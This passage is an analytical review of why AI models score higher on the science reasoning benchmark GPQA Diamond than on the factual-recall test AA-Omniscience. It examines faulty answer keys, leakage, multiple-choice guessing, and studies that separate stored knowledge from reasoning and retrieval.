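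When many models give the same "wrong" answer, the question itself may be faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong, and it reproduces three on which the models gave the same answer. One refers to a figure that the dataset does not include. On another, the models chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. In the third, a typo garbled the keyed answer. No clinician has reviewed these questions, so they are only suspected to be faulty.

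Automatic screening can't replace expert review. The broadest screen in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found only four of the nine flawed questions that experts had identified in a 373-question sample of MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark. It also wrongly flagged seven others.

### Leaked questions

GPQA has been public since 2023, and anyone who copies its questions onto a web page may be adding them to a future model's training data. A model that would score A without memorisation scores m + (1 − m)A if it has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions. For example, a model that would score 85% scores 88% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. The gain is small because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway.

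Developers can search their training data for a benchmark's wording, but outsiders usually can't, so they look for signs of leakage in the scores. They can keep some questions private, as HLE does. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably seen the public ones. They can also alter the public questions so that a memorised answer is no longer correct.

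*VeRA* (2026) uses programs to generate variants of a question and compute their answers. Variants meant to be harder than the original are accepted only if they pass an extra check. A judge sees five answers in random order, two of them copies of the program's answer and three deliberately altered, and must classify at least four correctly. In a trial on 50 competition mathematics problems, this rule accepted one bad item and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five would have accepted no bad items but rejected 14 good ones.

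On science questions, comparing scores on originals and variants showed no sign of leakage. Sixteen frontier models averaged 79.27% on original GPQA Diamond questions and 79.42% on variants, according to *Scientific Question Answering on GPQA Diamond (VeRA-E)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. If the models had memorised a fifth of the original answers, they would have averaged about four points higher on the originals than on the variants.

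One or two models could still have seen the questions without the average showing it, and the result dates from January 2026, before today's leading models. The method also suits calculations better than recall, because a program can change the numbers in a chemistry problem and compute a new answer, but a question about which protein a gene encodes has no numbers to change. A model that has memorised the leaked answer to a recall question does know that fact, so its score is misleading only as a guide to how many other facts it knows.

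Small score differences between original and altered questions can be noise. In *ThinkBench* (2025), the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.9% higher on altered Diamond questions than on the originals, which the paper attributes to guessing. On 198 four-option questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about three percentage points from one set to the next.

### What multiple choice adds

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

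s = k + (1 − k)/4

A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options scores 40% on average, so half of its score comes from guessing. If s is the score and k is the share of answers the model knows, then k = (4s − 1)/3. At a score of 96.3%, guessing contributes just over one percentage point.

A model that can rule out some of the options gains more from guessing. If it can always eliminate two wrong ones, it has an even chance on each question it doesn't know, and its score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 96.3% would then mean it knows 92.6% of the answers.

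Answer options can help a model in ways that neither formula covers. If the model calculates a value that isn't on the list, the mismatch indicates a mistake and the model can try again. It may also recognise a name that it could not have produced unaided. This second advantage matters for a comparison with AA-Omniscience, where the model has to supply the name itself.

HLE has both formats, and its creators found that models did better on the multiple-choice questions, even though these have at least five options. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options, because the two groups contain different questions and the entry rule was looser for multiple choice, where some questions could be included even if a model answered them correctly.

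Giving a model the same questions with and without options would be a fairer test, but some questions make no sense without their options, such as the GPQA question about which of four structures is *not* involved in a gene therapy. An alternative is to keep the options and either add "none of the above" or replace the right answer with it. A model that relies on picking the most plausible option should then do worse.

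*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* tried masking text and inserting a "no answer" choice, and found that the overall pattern of probabilities across the options changed only moderately. This doesn't show how many correct answers a model would lose. The medical question with the garbled key in *From Small to Large* was an accidental test of the same kind, because it had no properly written correct option. The models still converged on one of the other options. One question can't establish a rate, so it remains unclear how much accuracy the newest models would lose on science questions in this format.

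### How much of the gap these faults could explain

Claude Fable 5.1 scores 93% on GPQA Diamond and 67% on AA-Omniscience, a gap of 26 points. Faulty answer keys in GPQA lower the GPQA score, so the gap looks smaller than it is. Excluding seven bad questions would raise that score by about three points at most.

The answer options, by contrast, inflate the science score. Correcting for random guessing lowers it from 93.4% to 91.2%, and assuming that the model can always rule out two options lowers it to 86.8%. Leaks also inflate science scores, but they are a poor explanation for a gap this large. To lift a model from 67% to 93%, its training data would have had to contain the answers to about 80% of the questions, and the tests on altered questions found no leakage on that scale in earlier models.

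Wrong answer keys in AA-Omniscience could matter more. Artificial Analysis chose its questions partly because models found them hard, which also tends to select faulty questions. If a share f of the keys is wrong and the model knows the correct answers to those questions as often as to the others, its true accuracy is its measured accuracy divided by 1 − f. Fable 5.1's true accuracy would be 71% if 5% of the keys were wrong and 74% if 10% were. Closing the gap completely would require 28% of the keys to be wrong.

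HLE's fault rate is close to that, so the possibility deserves a proper audit, but AA-Omniscience's rate is probably much lower. Its answers come from official documents and reference works, whereas HLE's came from contributors competing for prizes. The best models answer most AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so its filter was also less severe. A fault rate of 5% to 10% seems a reasonable guess. At 5%, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate would also be about 70% instead of the measured 73%, because some answers marked wrong would be right.

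On these estimates, faulty keys and answer options together might account for 2 to 10 of the 26 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of harder questions for the factual test or a real difference between recalling facts and reasoning with them.

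## Experiments that separate scientific knowledge from reasoning

GPQA Diamond and AA-Omniscience differ in difficulty, format and subject, so comparing their scores can't show whether models are worse at recalling facts than at reasoning with them. Several research groups have tried to control for more of these differences. Some sort existing questions by whether they require knowledge or reasoning. Others give a model the relevant facts and measure how much its score rises. Still others write pairs of problems that need the same steps but different facts.

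### Sorting medical questions

In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks, including parts of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, by whether they mainly test reasoning or knowledge. They trained a classifier on about 2,270 questions from MedXpertQA, a collection of medical questions whose creators had already labelled each one this way. The classifier builds on PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, and estimates the probability that a new question needs reasoning.

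Under their definition, a person can solve a recall question by remembering a single biomedical fact or concept, such as which element causes the livestock disease blind staggers (selenium). A reasoning question needs several steps or a judgement based on several findings. In one of their examples, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, and is pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. The solver has to infer pesticide poisoning before choosing a treatment.

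The classifier put 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. On 100 MedXpertQA questions not used in its training, it agreed with the original labels 81% of the time. Two medically trained annotators agreed with them 79% of the time, so the classifier does about as well as people, who often disagree on this task. A much simpler program that used only the question's word count reached 72%. Much of what the classifier detects may therefore be length, since a case history takes more words than a request for a fact.

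The 32.8% figure is uncertain. Medical experts also labelled 100 questions from the other benchmarks, half from each of the classifier's two groups, and agreed with it on 85. If the 15 disagreements were split evenly between the groups, the experts' labels would imply that about 38% of all questions need reasoning. The share would be 23% if all 15 were in the reasoning group and 53% if all were in the recall group. It also depends on the cut-off, since the classifier counted a question as reasoning only if the probability was at least 75%. Recall questions are probably the majority, but they could easily be less than two thirds.

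Other groups have used a general-purpose model to sort the questions. For *MediQAl* (2025), a collection of French medical questions, GPT-4o assigned the labels, and reviewers judged 72 of 858 (8.4%) to be wrong. This error rate is not directly comparable with the 81% agreement, because the reviewers counted only explicit mistakes, which is a more forgiving test than labelling each question from scratch.

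Thapa and colleagues then compared models on the two groups:

| Model | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.9% | 13.8 points |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 36.0% | 12.4 points |

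Every model did worse on the reasoning questions. Someone who had seen only GPQA Diamond and AA-Omniscience scores might have expected the opposite.

Lower scores on multi-step questions don't show that reasoning is the weaker skill, because those questions usually require more facts as well. Suppose a model recalls each fact independently with probability 0.9 and never makes an error of logic. It would answer 90% of one-fact questions correctly but have all the facts it needs for only 73% of three-fact questions (0.9³), a 17-point gap due entirely to recall.

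Asking Llama 3.1 8B to work step by step raised its score by 8.5 points on recall questions but by only 4.7 on reasoning questions. If writing out the steps helped only with inference, the reasoning questions should have shown the larger gain. Writing may also help the model find facts, or the recall group may contain many questions that really need a few steps.

The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-4o suggests the opposite. The reasoning model, o4-mini, leads by 4 points on recall questions and by 10 on reasoning questions. But the two models were trained separately, whereas the Llama test changed only the instructions.

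Thapa and colleagues also began each model's answer with a tentative wrong guess. MedReason-8B, a small medical model, fell from 54.9% to 28.1% on recall questions and from 41.2% to 16.8% on reasoning questions, mostly because it adopted the suggested answer. The scores of o4-mini hardly changed. The wrong guess did not alter the facts stored in MedReason's weights, yet the model gave only about half as many correct recall answers. Recall scores therefore depend partly on how easily a wrong suggestion changes a model's answer, as well as on whether the model has stored the fact.

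### Questions that benefit from more effort

Li and colleagues built SciReas-Pro without using labels, by selecting questions that o3-mini or o4-mini solved only at high reasoning effort. This selection builds in a benefit from extra effort for those two models, so the useful evidence comes from other models. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher at high effort than at low effort on the full SciReas suite, and 12 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference grew from 0.4 to 2.3 points.

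The result doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. Li and colleagues repeated the selection with Qwen3-32B, keeping 3,208 questions that it solved only with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek's standard model, V3, by 33 points on these questions, compared with 12.5 on the whole suite. Extra reasoning evidently tends to help different models on the same questions.

Some of the questions in SciReas-Pro were probably selected by luck. It includes 21 questions from SciEval, one of the ten source benchmarks, even though high reasoning effort barely changed the SciEval scores of o3-mini (−0.4 points) and o4-mini (+0.4 points). With so little overall change, the models' answers to most of those 21 questions probably went from wrong to right by chance, while a similar number of other answers went from right to wrong.

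The published counts also don't match the stated rule. High effort raised o3-mini's score on SciBench, a set of 692 calculation problems, by 20.3 points, a net gain of about 140 questions. The rule should have kept all of these, but SciReas-Pro has only 40 questions from SciBench. Li and colleagues must have applied a further filter or used different runs. The set is still useful as a collection of questions on which high effort helps, but its size is a poor estimate of how common such questions are.

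### Giving a weak model a strong model's facts

If a model fails a question but answers it correctly when given the relevant facts, it either lacked those facts or failed to retrieve them. Li and colleagues based a procedure called KRUX on this idea and applied it to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, first answers a benchmark question and writes out a reasoning trace. R1 then lists the separate facts in the trace, with instructions to rewrite each as a general statement and leave out the details of the question. The small model receives this list, followed by the question, and answers. Since the order of the facts might matter, Li and colleagues shuffled each list five ways and averaged the scores.

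They checked for leaked answers in two ways. They read the lists from 300 traces and found none that referred to a particular option, gave away the answer or added something missing from the trace. They also gave each small model a list of facts extracted from its own trace. On GPQA, Qwen's score went from 35.3% without the list to 34.2% with it, and Llama's went from 28.1% to 29.1%. They took the lack of improvement as a sign that extraction adds no hidden help.

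To compare supplied facts with training in reasoning, Li and colleagues trained further versions of both models on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. One version studied about 462,000 mathematics problems, another about 512,000 science and technical questions from the website StackExchange, and a third studied both sets. These are the GPQA scores:

| Model | With its own facts | With R1's facts |
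|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, mathematics training | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, science training | 41.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen, both | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, mathematics training | 36.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama, science training | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama, both | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Giving the original Qwen model facts from R1 raised its score from 35.3% to 47.2%. After the usual correction for guessing among four options, the share of questions it could answer without guessing rose from 14% to 30%. The versions with reasoning training scored only 39% to 42% without R1's facts.

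Training and facts each helped, and their effects roughly added up. Compared with the original Qwen model using its own facts, R1's facts alone raised the score by 13 points, the combined training alone raised it by between 6 and 7, and the two together raised it by 20. If training had merely supplied the same facts, the joint gain should have been smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

GPQA has 448 questions, so the difference between two scores typically varies by about three points by chance. The 12-point rise is well outside that range. The 5.6-point lead over the best trained version is less certain, but the same pattern appears for Llama and on LabBench, a test of practical biology. The one exception is a selection from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, where Llama scored 60.5% with R1's facts, while the version with both kinds of training scored 63.8% without them.

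### Do the supplied facts give away the answer?

A list of facts from a successful trace also identifies which facts matter. The small model gets the nine statements that R1 used for this question, rather than having to select from everything it might recall about genes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may narrow the search, whether or not the small model had already learned the facts.

Their own example shows that the help can go further. The Morpholino question asks which of four structures (a lariat, an antisense strand, an R-loop or a polyA tail) is not involved in the gene therapy. According to R1's list, Morpholinos are antisense molecules and lariats form during splicing, which rules out two options. The list also describes R-loops as not directly involved in this kind of splicing, and adding the polyA tail as unrelated to skipping segments. A reader who knew no biology could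 match the list against the options and have an even chance of picking the R-loop, the correct answer.

The list from Qwen's own trace even includes the answer to the question, though it was supposed to contain no answers. The answer, listed as a "fact", is that using a Morpholino to skip a segment doesn't involve R-loops.

Giving a model its own facts can't detect this kind of leak. If the list contains the answer Qwen has already reached, Qwen will repeat that answer, right or wrong, and its score will stay the same. A leak can raise the score only when the list comes from a better model, which this check doesn't cover.

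If R1 answers 75% of the questions correctly, and a small model copies R1's answer whenever the list reveals it, each leak raises the small model's chance of success by about 40 points, from 35% to 75%. Leaks in 30% of the lists would then account for the whole 12-point rise. A rate that high seems unlikely because readers found no leaks in 300 lists, but the printed example suggests that the readers were lenient. Leaks probably explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

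In another test on the MMLU-Pro questions, Li and colleagues mixed each list of facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The average gain across the eight models fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. They argue that if the gain had come from hints, it should have largely disappeared. However, the mixture still contained the original facts, along with any hints in them. The test does show that picking out the relevant facts is part of the task, since the models lost about a third of the benefit when they had to do it. Removing every statement that mentions one of the answer options would be a better test for hints.

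The small size of the models limits the result more than the leaks do. Models with seven or eight billion weights hold far fewer facts than frontier models, so missing facts are likely to be their main weakness. The best models now answer about 96% of GPQA Diamond correctly, which leaves almost no room for supplied facts to raise their scores. KRUX shows that missing facts can lower scores on what people call a reasoning test, but it doesn't measure how much they limit today's best models on harder questions.

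### Mathematics training and scientific facts

Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's GPQA score by 4 points and Llama's by 8, although the problems contained little or no biology or chemistry. The models might have learned useful facts from the training, or become better at using facts they already had.

Li and colleagues turned each fact that the mathematics-trained Qwen had written in its GPQA traces into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong answers. Training barely changed how many of the facts the models could recognise. The original Qwen answered 72.3% of the questions correctly and the trained version 73.0%, while the original Llama model scored 70.9% and its trained version 68.9%.

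They then gave the original Qwen the facts from the trained version's traces instead of its own, and its score on the MMLU-Pro questions rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. The same model did the reasoning in both cases, so the trained version's traces must have contained more useful facts. Together, the two results suggest that training on mathematics made the model better at retrieving relevant scientific knowledge it already had.

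The quiz's answer key is flawed because it is based on statements a small model wrote. The trained Qwen got 27% of the questions wrong even though it had produced the underlying statements itself. Some of those statements were probably false or badly worded, like the misleading one about lariats in its trace for the gene therapy question. The quiz also tests whether a model can recognise a fact among several options, which is easier than producing it unprompted. A model can therefore pass the quiz and still fail to recall the fact when a question requires it, which fits the idea that retrieval was the problem.

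Medical training produced a similar pattern. In the preprint *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), Thapa and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained on worked medical answers and gave it reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard reasoning questions. Its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.0% on reasoning questions and from 60.5% to 63.6% on recall questions. Reinforcement learning on hard recall questions instead gave nearly the same results, with 48.7% on reasoning questions and 62.7% on recall questions. The models may also have learned new medical facts from this training, which is much less likely with mathematics problems.

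The mathematics result matters more than the effect of supplied facts for explaining the gap between science benchmarks and factual tests, because it shows how a GPQA score can rise without any increase in the model's knowledge. Better retrieval helps a model answer questions when the facts are in its weights, but it can't supply facts the model didn't learn in training. Testing whether better retrieval also helps with questions that ask only for a single fact requires different experiments.

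### Pairs of problems with the same steps

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to vary the knowledge a problem requires while keeping the reasoning the same. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair come from different sciences and are meant to require the same sequence of three to five steps but entirely different knowledge.

In their example pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres. The solver recalls the gas law PV = nRT, substitutes the numbers and gets 1.0 atmosphere. The chemistry problem is to find the pH of a weak acid with a concentration C of 0.10 moles per litre and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls pH = −log √(KₐC), substitutes the numbers and gets about 2.9. In both problems the solver recalls a formula, substitutes and calculates, although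 the second calculation also needs a square root and a logarithm.

Most of the starting problems came from existing benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their partners. A panel of three models, including Claude, accepted 217 of the 429 candidate pairs. The final 144 pairs came from those 217. Two annotators with PhDs rated 50 of the candidate pairs. Among the panel-accepted pairs on which the two annotators agreed, they endorsed 94%.

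Abdaljalil and colleagues then made five comparisons, each between a reasoning model, or a model with its reasoning mode on, and a standard counterpart. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning model solved a problem that its counterpart got wrong. They argue that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, because both require the same steps, while better recall may help with only one. Counting each pair once per comparison, they found gains in 69 cases, and in 63 of these (91%) only one of the two problems improved. They call these gains "knowledge-dependent" and conclude that reasoning modes work mainly by retrieving more facts.

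### Why one-sided gains are what chance would produce

The conclusion doesn't follow, because rare events seldom strike the same pair twice. The 63 one-sided cases contain one gain each and the other six contain two, for a total of 75 gains. Five comparisons on 288 problems make 1,440 trials, so the gain rate is 5.2%. If gains fell at random, with probability g on each problem, the share of affected pairs with only one gain would be

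2g(1 − g) / (1 − (1 − g)²) = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)

With g = 0.052, this comes to 97%. A process that involved neither knowledge nor reasoning would therefore have produced a higher "knowledge-dependent" figure than the 91% observed.

There were six double gains, whereas chance would produce about two. The probability of six or more by luck is only 2% to 3%, so gains do seem to cluster within pairs, as they would if reasoning helped with shared steps. This is weak evidence against the paper's conclusion, since four of the six came from a single comparison (QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B) and the two problems in a pair may also be similar in difficulty.

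Another fault of the measure is that a gain is possible only where the standard model failed, so a pair in which it solved one problem can never show a double gain. GPT-4o-mini solved 61.5% of the problems. A perfect reasoner would solve all of them, for a gain rate of 38.5%. If GPT-4o-mini's failures fell independently within pairs, the formula would give a one-sided share of 76%, so about three quarters of the perfect reasoner's gains would count as knowledge-dependent, whatever their cause.

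The gains may also not have been real. Two of the comparisons ran the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems only with reasoning on and 20 only with it off. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 8 only with it on and 9 only with it off. Because the gains and losses nearly cancel, they are probably random variation. The prompt told the models to think step by step in both modes, which may be why switching modes made so little difference.

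Faulty pairs bias the result in the same direction. In one printed example, both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, and the answer key gives 0.6247 for both. That is correct for the first problem, but the second has different numbers and its answer is about 0.878. A model that solves the second problem correctly gets no credit, so any gain on this pair would show up only on the first problem. Both problems also require the same knowledge, the normal distribution, although one is labelled physics and the other chemistry.

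A fairer analysis would use only pairs in which the standard model failed both problems, run each model several times, and compare the number of pairs with gains on both problems to the number expected by chance. The paired design suits this analysis, but the analysis would need many more than 144 pairs.

### o3-mini's low scores

Abdaljalil and colleagues also report that the ranking of o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini reversed between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19 points (56.1% to 36.9%). It lost by 25 points on IsoSci (36.8% to 61.5%) and by 19 on MMLU-STEM, a set of older and easier science questions (60.0% to 79.2%). They conclude that whether a reasoning model looks better or worse depends on the benchmark, and that o3-mini retrieves knowledge less efficiently.

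These scores are hard to believe. Li and colleagues measured o3-mini at 82% to 85% on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, on which it supposedly scored 60%. They also measured it at 63% to 74% on the full GPQA set, well above the 56% reported here for Diamond.

Invalid responses are one possible explanation. Across all benchmarks, 23% of requests to the models produced no valid response, mostly because the output hit a limit of 8,192 tokens. Abdaljalil and colleagues say they excluded these from the analysis, but the main scores seem to count them as wrong. When they dropped the invalid responses in a separate check, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on IsoSci rose from 37% to 54%.

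Lost responses can explain the result for Qwen3-32B, which lost 88 of its 288 IsoSci responses with reasoning on, but not the result for o3-mini, which lost only 12. Leaving those 12 out raises o3-mini's score from 36.8% to about 38%, still far below GPT-4o-mini's, so something else must have lowered its IsoSci score. Lost responses may have lowered its scores on the other benchmarks, for which there is no count by model.

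The answer-extraction program is a more likely cause. It first searched for "Final Answer" in bold type. If it didn't find that, it tried a few other patterns and then took the last number in the response. A model that wrote "Final Answer: B" in plain type after a calculation could be marked wrong, because the program might extract a number from the working instead of the letter. This would lower scores most in subjects with a lot of arithmetic, and o3-mini's MMLU-STEM scores fit that pattern, at 85% in biology, 52% in chemistry and 44% in physics. Such a response would also have been counted as valid, because the program did extract an answer from it.

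Only regrading the raw responses could confirm this. Until someone does that, a grading error is a better explanation for the reversal than any weakness in o3-mini's factual recall.

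## Whether thinking first helps a model recall facts

Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone made two small models better at using scientific facts they already had, which suggests that a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. Questions that ask for a single fact test this more cleanly, because no later step can go wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used such questions to separate errors on facts a model never stored from errors on facts it stored but could not retrieve. They also tested whether thinking helps, defining it as any working that a model writes before its answer, whether it was trained to do so or only told to.

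### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

Nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights, so Calderon and colleagues use the model's answers to infer whether it has stored the fact. In one test, they show the model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money stops after "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second test shows nearly the same text but ends with a direct question about the bassist. Both tests imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data. The model answers each test eight times without thinking first, and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A model that passes either test counts as having stored the fact.

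To count as knowing the fact, the model has to pass four tests without the article. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two work in reverse and ask for the band. The model takes these four both with and without thinking. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Stored, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
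| Recall with thinking | Stored, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Stored, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither stored nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Not stored, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the 2,150 facts, GPT-5 had stored 95%, and the newer GPT-5.2 had stored 92%. Without thinking first, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it had stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking first reduced these shares by more than half, to 11% and 12%.

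Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily retrieve more of what they store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

### How far the definitions create the gap

A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it must pass four out of four to count as knowing the fact. Suppose the article text gave no help and a model passed each test independently with probability 0.9. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% of them (0.9⁴), a 33-point gap without any retrieval problem. Results on related questions tend to be correlated, so the real distortion must be smaller, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

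Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It failed to recall about 35% of stored facts when all four questions were required, but 17% when only the direct questions were, which ask for the same name as the storage tests. Requiring the reverse questions as well accounts for about half of the apparent retrieval problem.

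The storage tests may also overstate how many facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that a reader couldn't guess from the text, but a hundred words about a band's city, year and other members can still narrow down the answer. Even so, a 17% failure rate on simple questions about facts the model can reproduce in context is substantial.

### Rare facts, reversed questions and first tokens

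Retrieval fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored. Thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

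A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, but the models Calderon and colleagues tested could recognise a name they had failed to produce. With four options to choose from, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. This is evidence against the conclusion some researchers drew from earlier work, that a model learns such a link in one direction only. Difficulty producing the name would lower a model's score more on AA-Omniscience than on GPQA, which lists the options.

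Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found further evidence that 16 open models store facts they fail to retrieve. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. If the answer were Canberra, the cue might be "Can". Among questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three English question sets.

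Giving a model the first token of the correct answer also gives it a hint, because the token rules out most wrong answers. To separate the effect of the hint from the model's own knowledge, Sok and colleagues looked at cases where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. They compared it with a wrong first token that began the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued more confidently from the correct token, which would be unexpected if they held no information about the answer. Reasoning first also fixed most of the errors that the correct token fixed. Supplying that token requires the answer key, so the method can diagnose errors but can't prevent them. When Sok and colleagues tried to find good first tokens without the key, they gained little, because the models ranked their own wrong tokens higher.

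### Switching thinking on and off

Some models let users turn thinking on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from the template-based set EntityQuestions, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and measured pass@k.

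Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with the number of tries. It nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA Verified. The benefit can't come mainly from breaking hard questions into steps, since about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step. The gain wasn't clearly larger on the rest, which the set's creators had labelled as needing reasoning or several steps.

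Gekhman and colleagues then tested why the traces helped. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever words the trace contains. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

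The model might work better in thinking mode whatever the filler's length, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. In a test of this, the model stayed in thinking mode but the filler sentence appeared only once. This helped less than the full-length filler, so length itself mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

One question was when the food scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with long filler, but not with the single sentence.

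The words in a trace can also help by bringing up related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace and removed any statement that gave the correct answer or the model's own answer. The same model, with thinking off, did better when given this list than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model had named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly once it had a list of the earlier kings.

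This resembles the KRUX experiment, except that the facts came from the model itself rather than a stronger one. The filter left in mentions of the answer that didn't tie it to the question, so some lists may still have hinted at the answer by including the right name.

The shares of the benefit that come from facts and from extra computation depend on the number of tries. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to related facts, but half the weight in their summary measure falls on scores with more than 70 tries. On a single try, the scores with ordinary traces were 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, meaningless text produced about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and almost nine tenths on EntityQuestions, so a user who asks once would get most of the benefit from the extra computation.

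### When a trace contains a false fact

A model that generates related facts before answering may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question, and excluded traces with no checkable facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

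Differences in question difficulty could explain this gap even if the false facts do no harm. A model that knows little about an obscure painter will make more mistakes in its trace and also give more wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean traces and ten faulty ones, and dropped those that the model always or never got right. They then plotted each question's success rate with faulty traces against its success rate with clean traces. If false facts did no harm, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. If the line runs through zero, a slope of 0.84 implies that a question answered correctly 60% of the time with clean traces would be answered correctly about 50% of the time with faulty ones.

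These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a success rate based on as few as ten traces depends heavily on chance. Chance variation in the clean traces places some questions too far right on the horizontal axis and others too far left, which makes the fitted line flatter than the true relationship. Noise alone could therefore produce a slope somewhat below 1. The average difference in success rate between clean and faulty traces on each question would be a better measure.

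The comparison also can't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since a poor start could have led to both. Planting false facts in otherwise identical traces would test this directly. Thapa and colleagues ran a similar test by beginning answers with a wrong guess, which badly misled a small medical model but hardly affected o4-mini. False facts in a trace probably lower accuracy, but by less than the 15-point gap suggests.

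Selecting better reasoning traces improved accuracy modestly. Keeping only traces that recalled facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. The second method uses web search to check the facts, and a user with web search could look up the answer directly.

### When more thinking doesn't help

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models at several levels of thinking on 800 SimpleQA questions and on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

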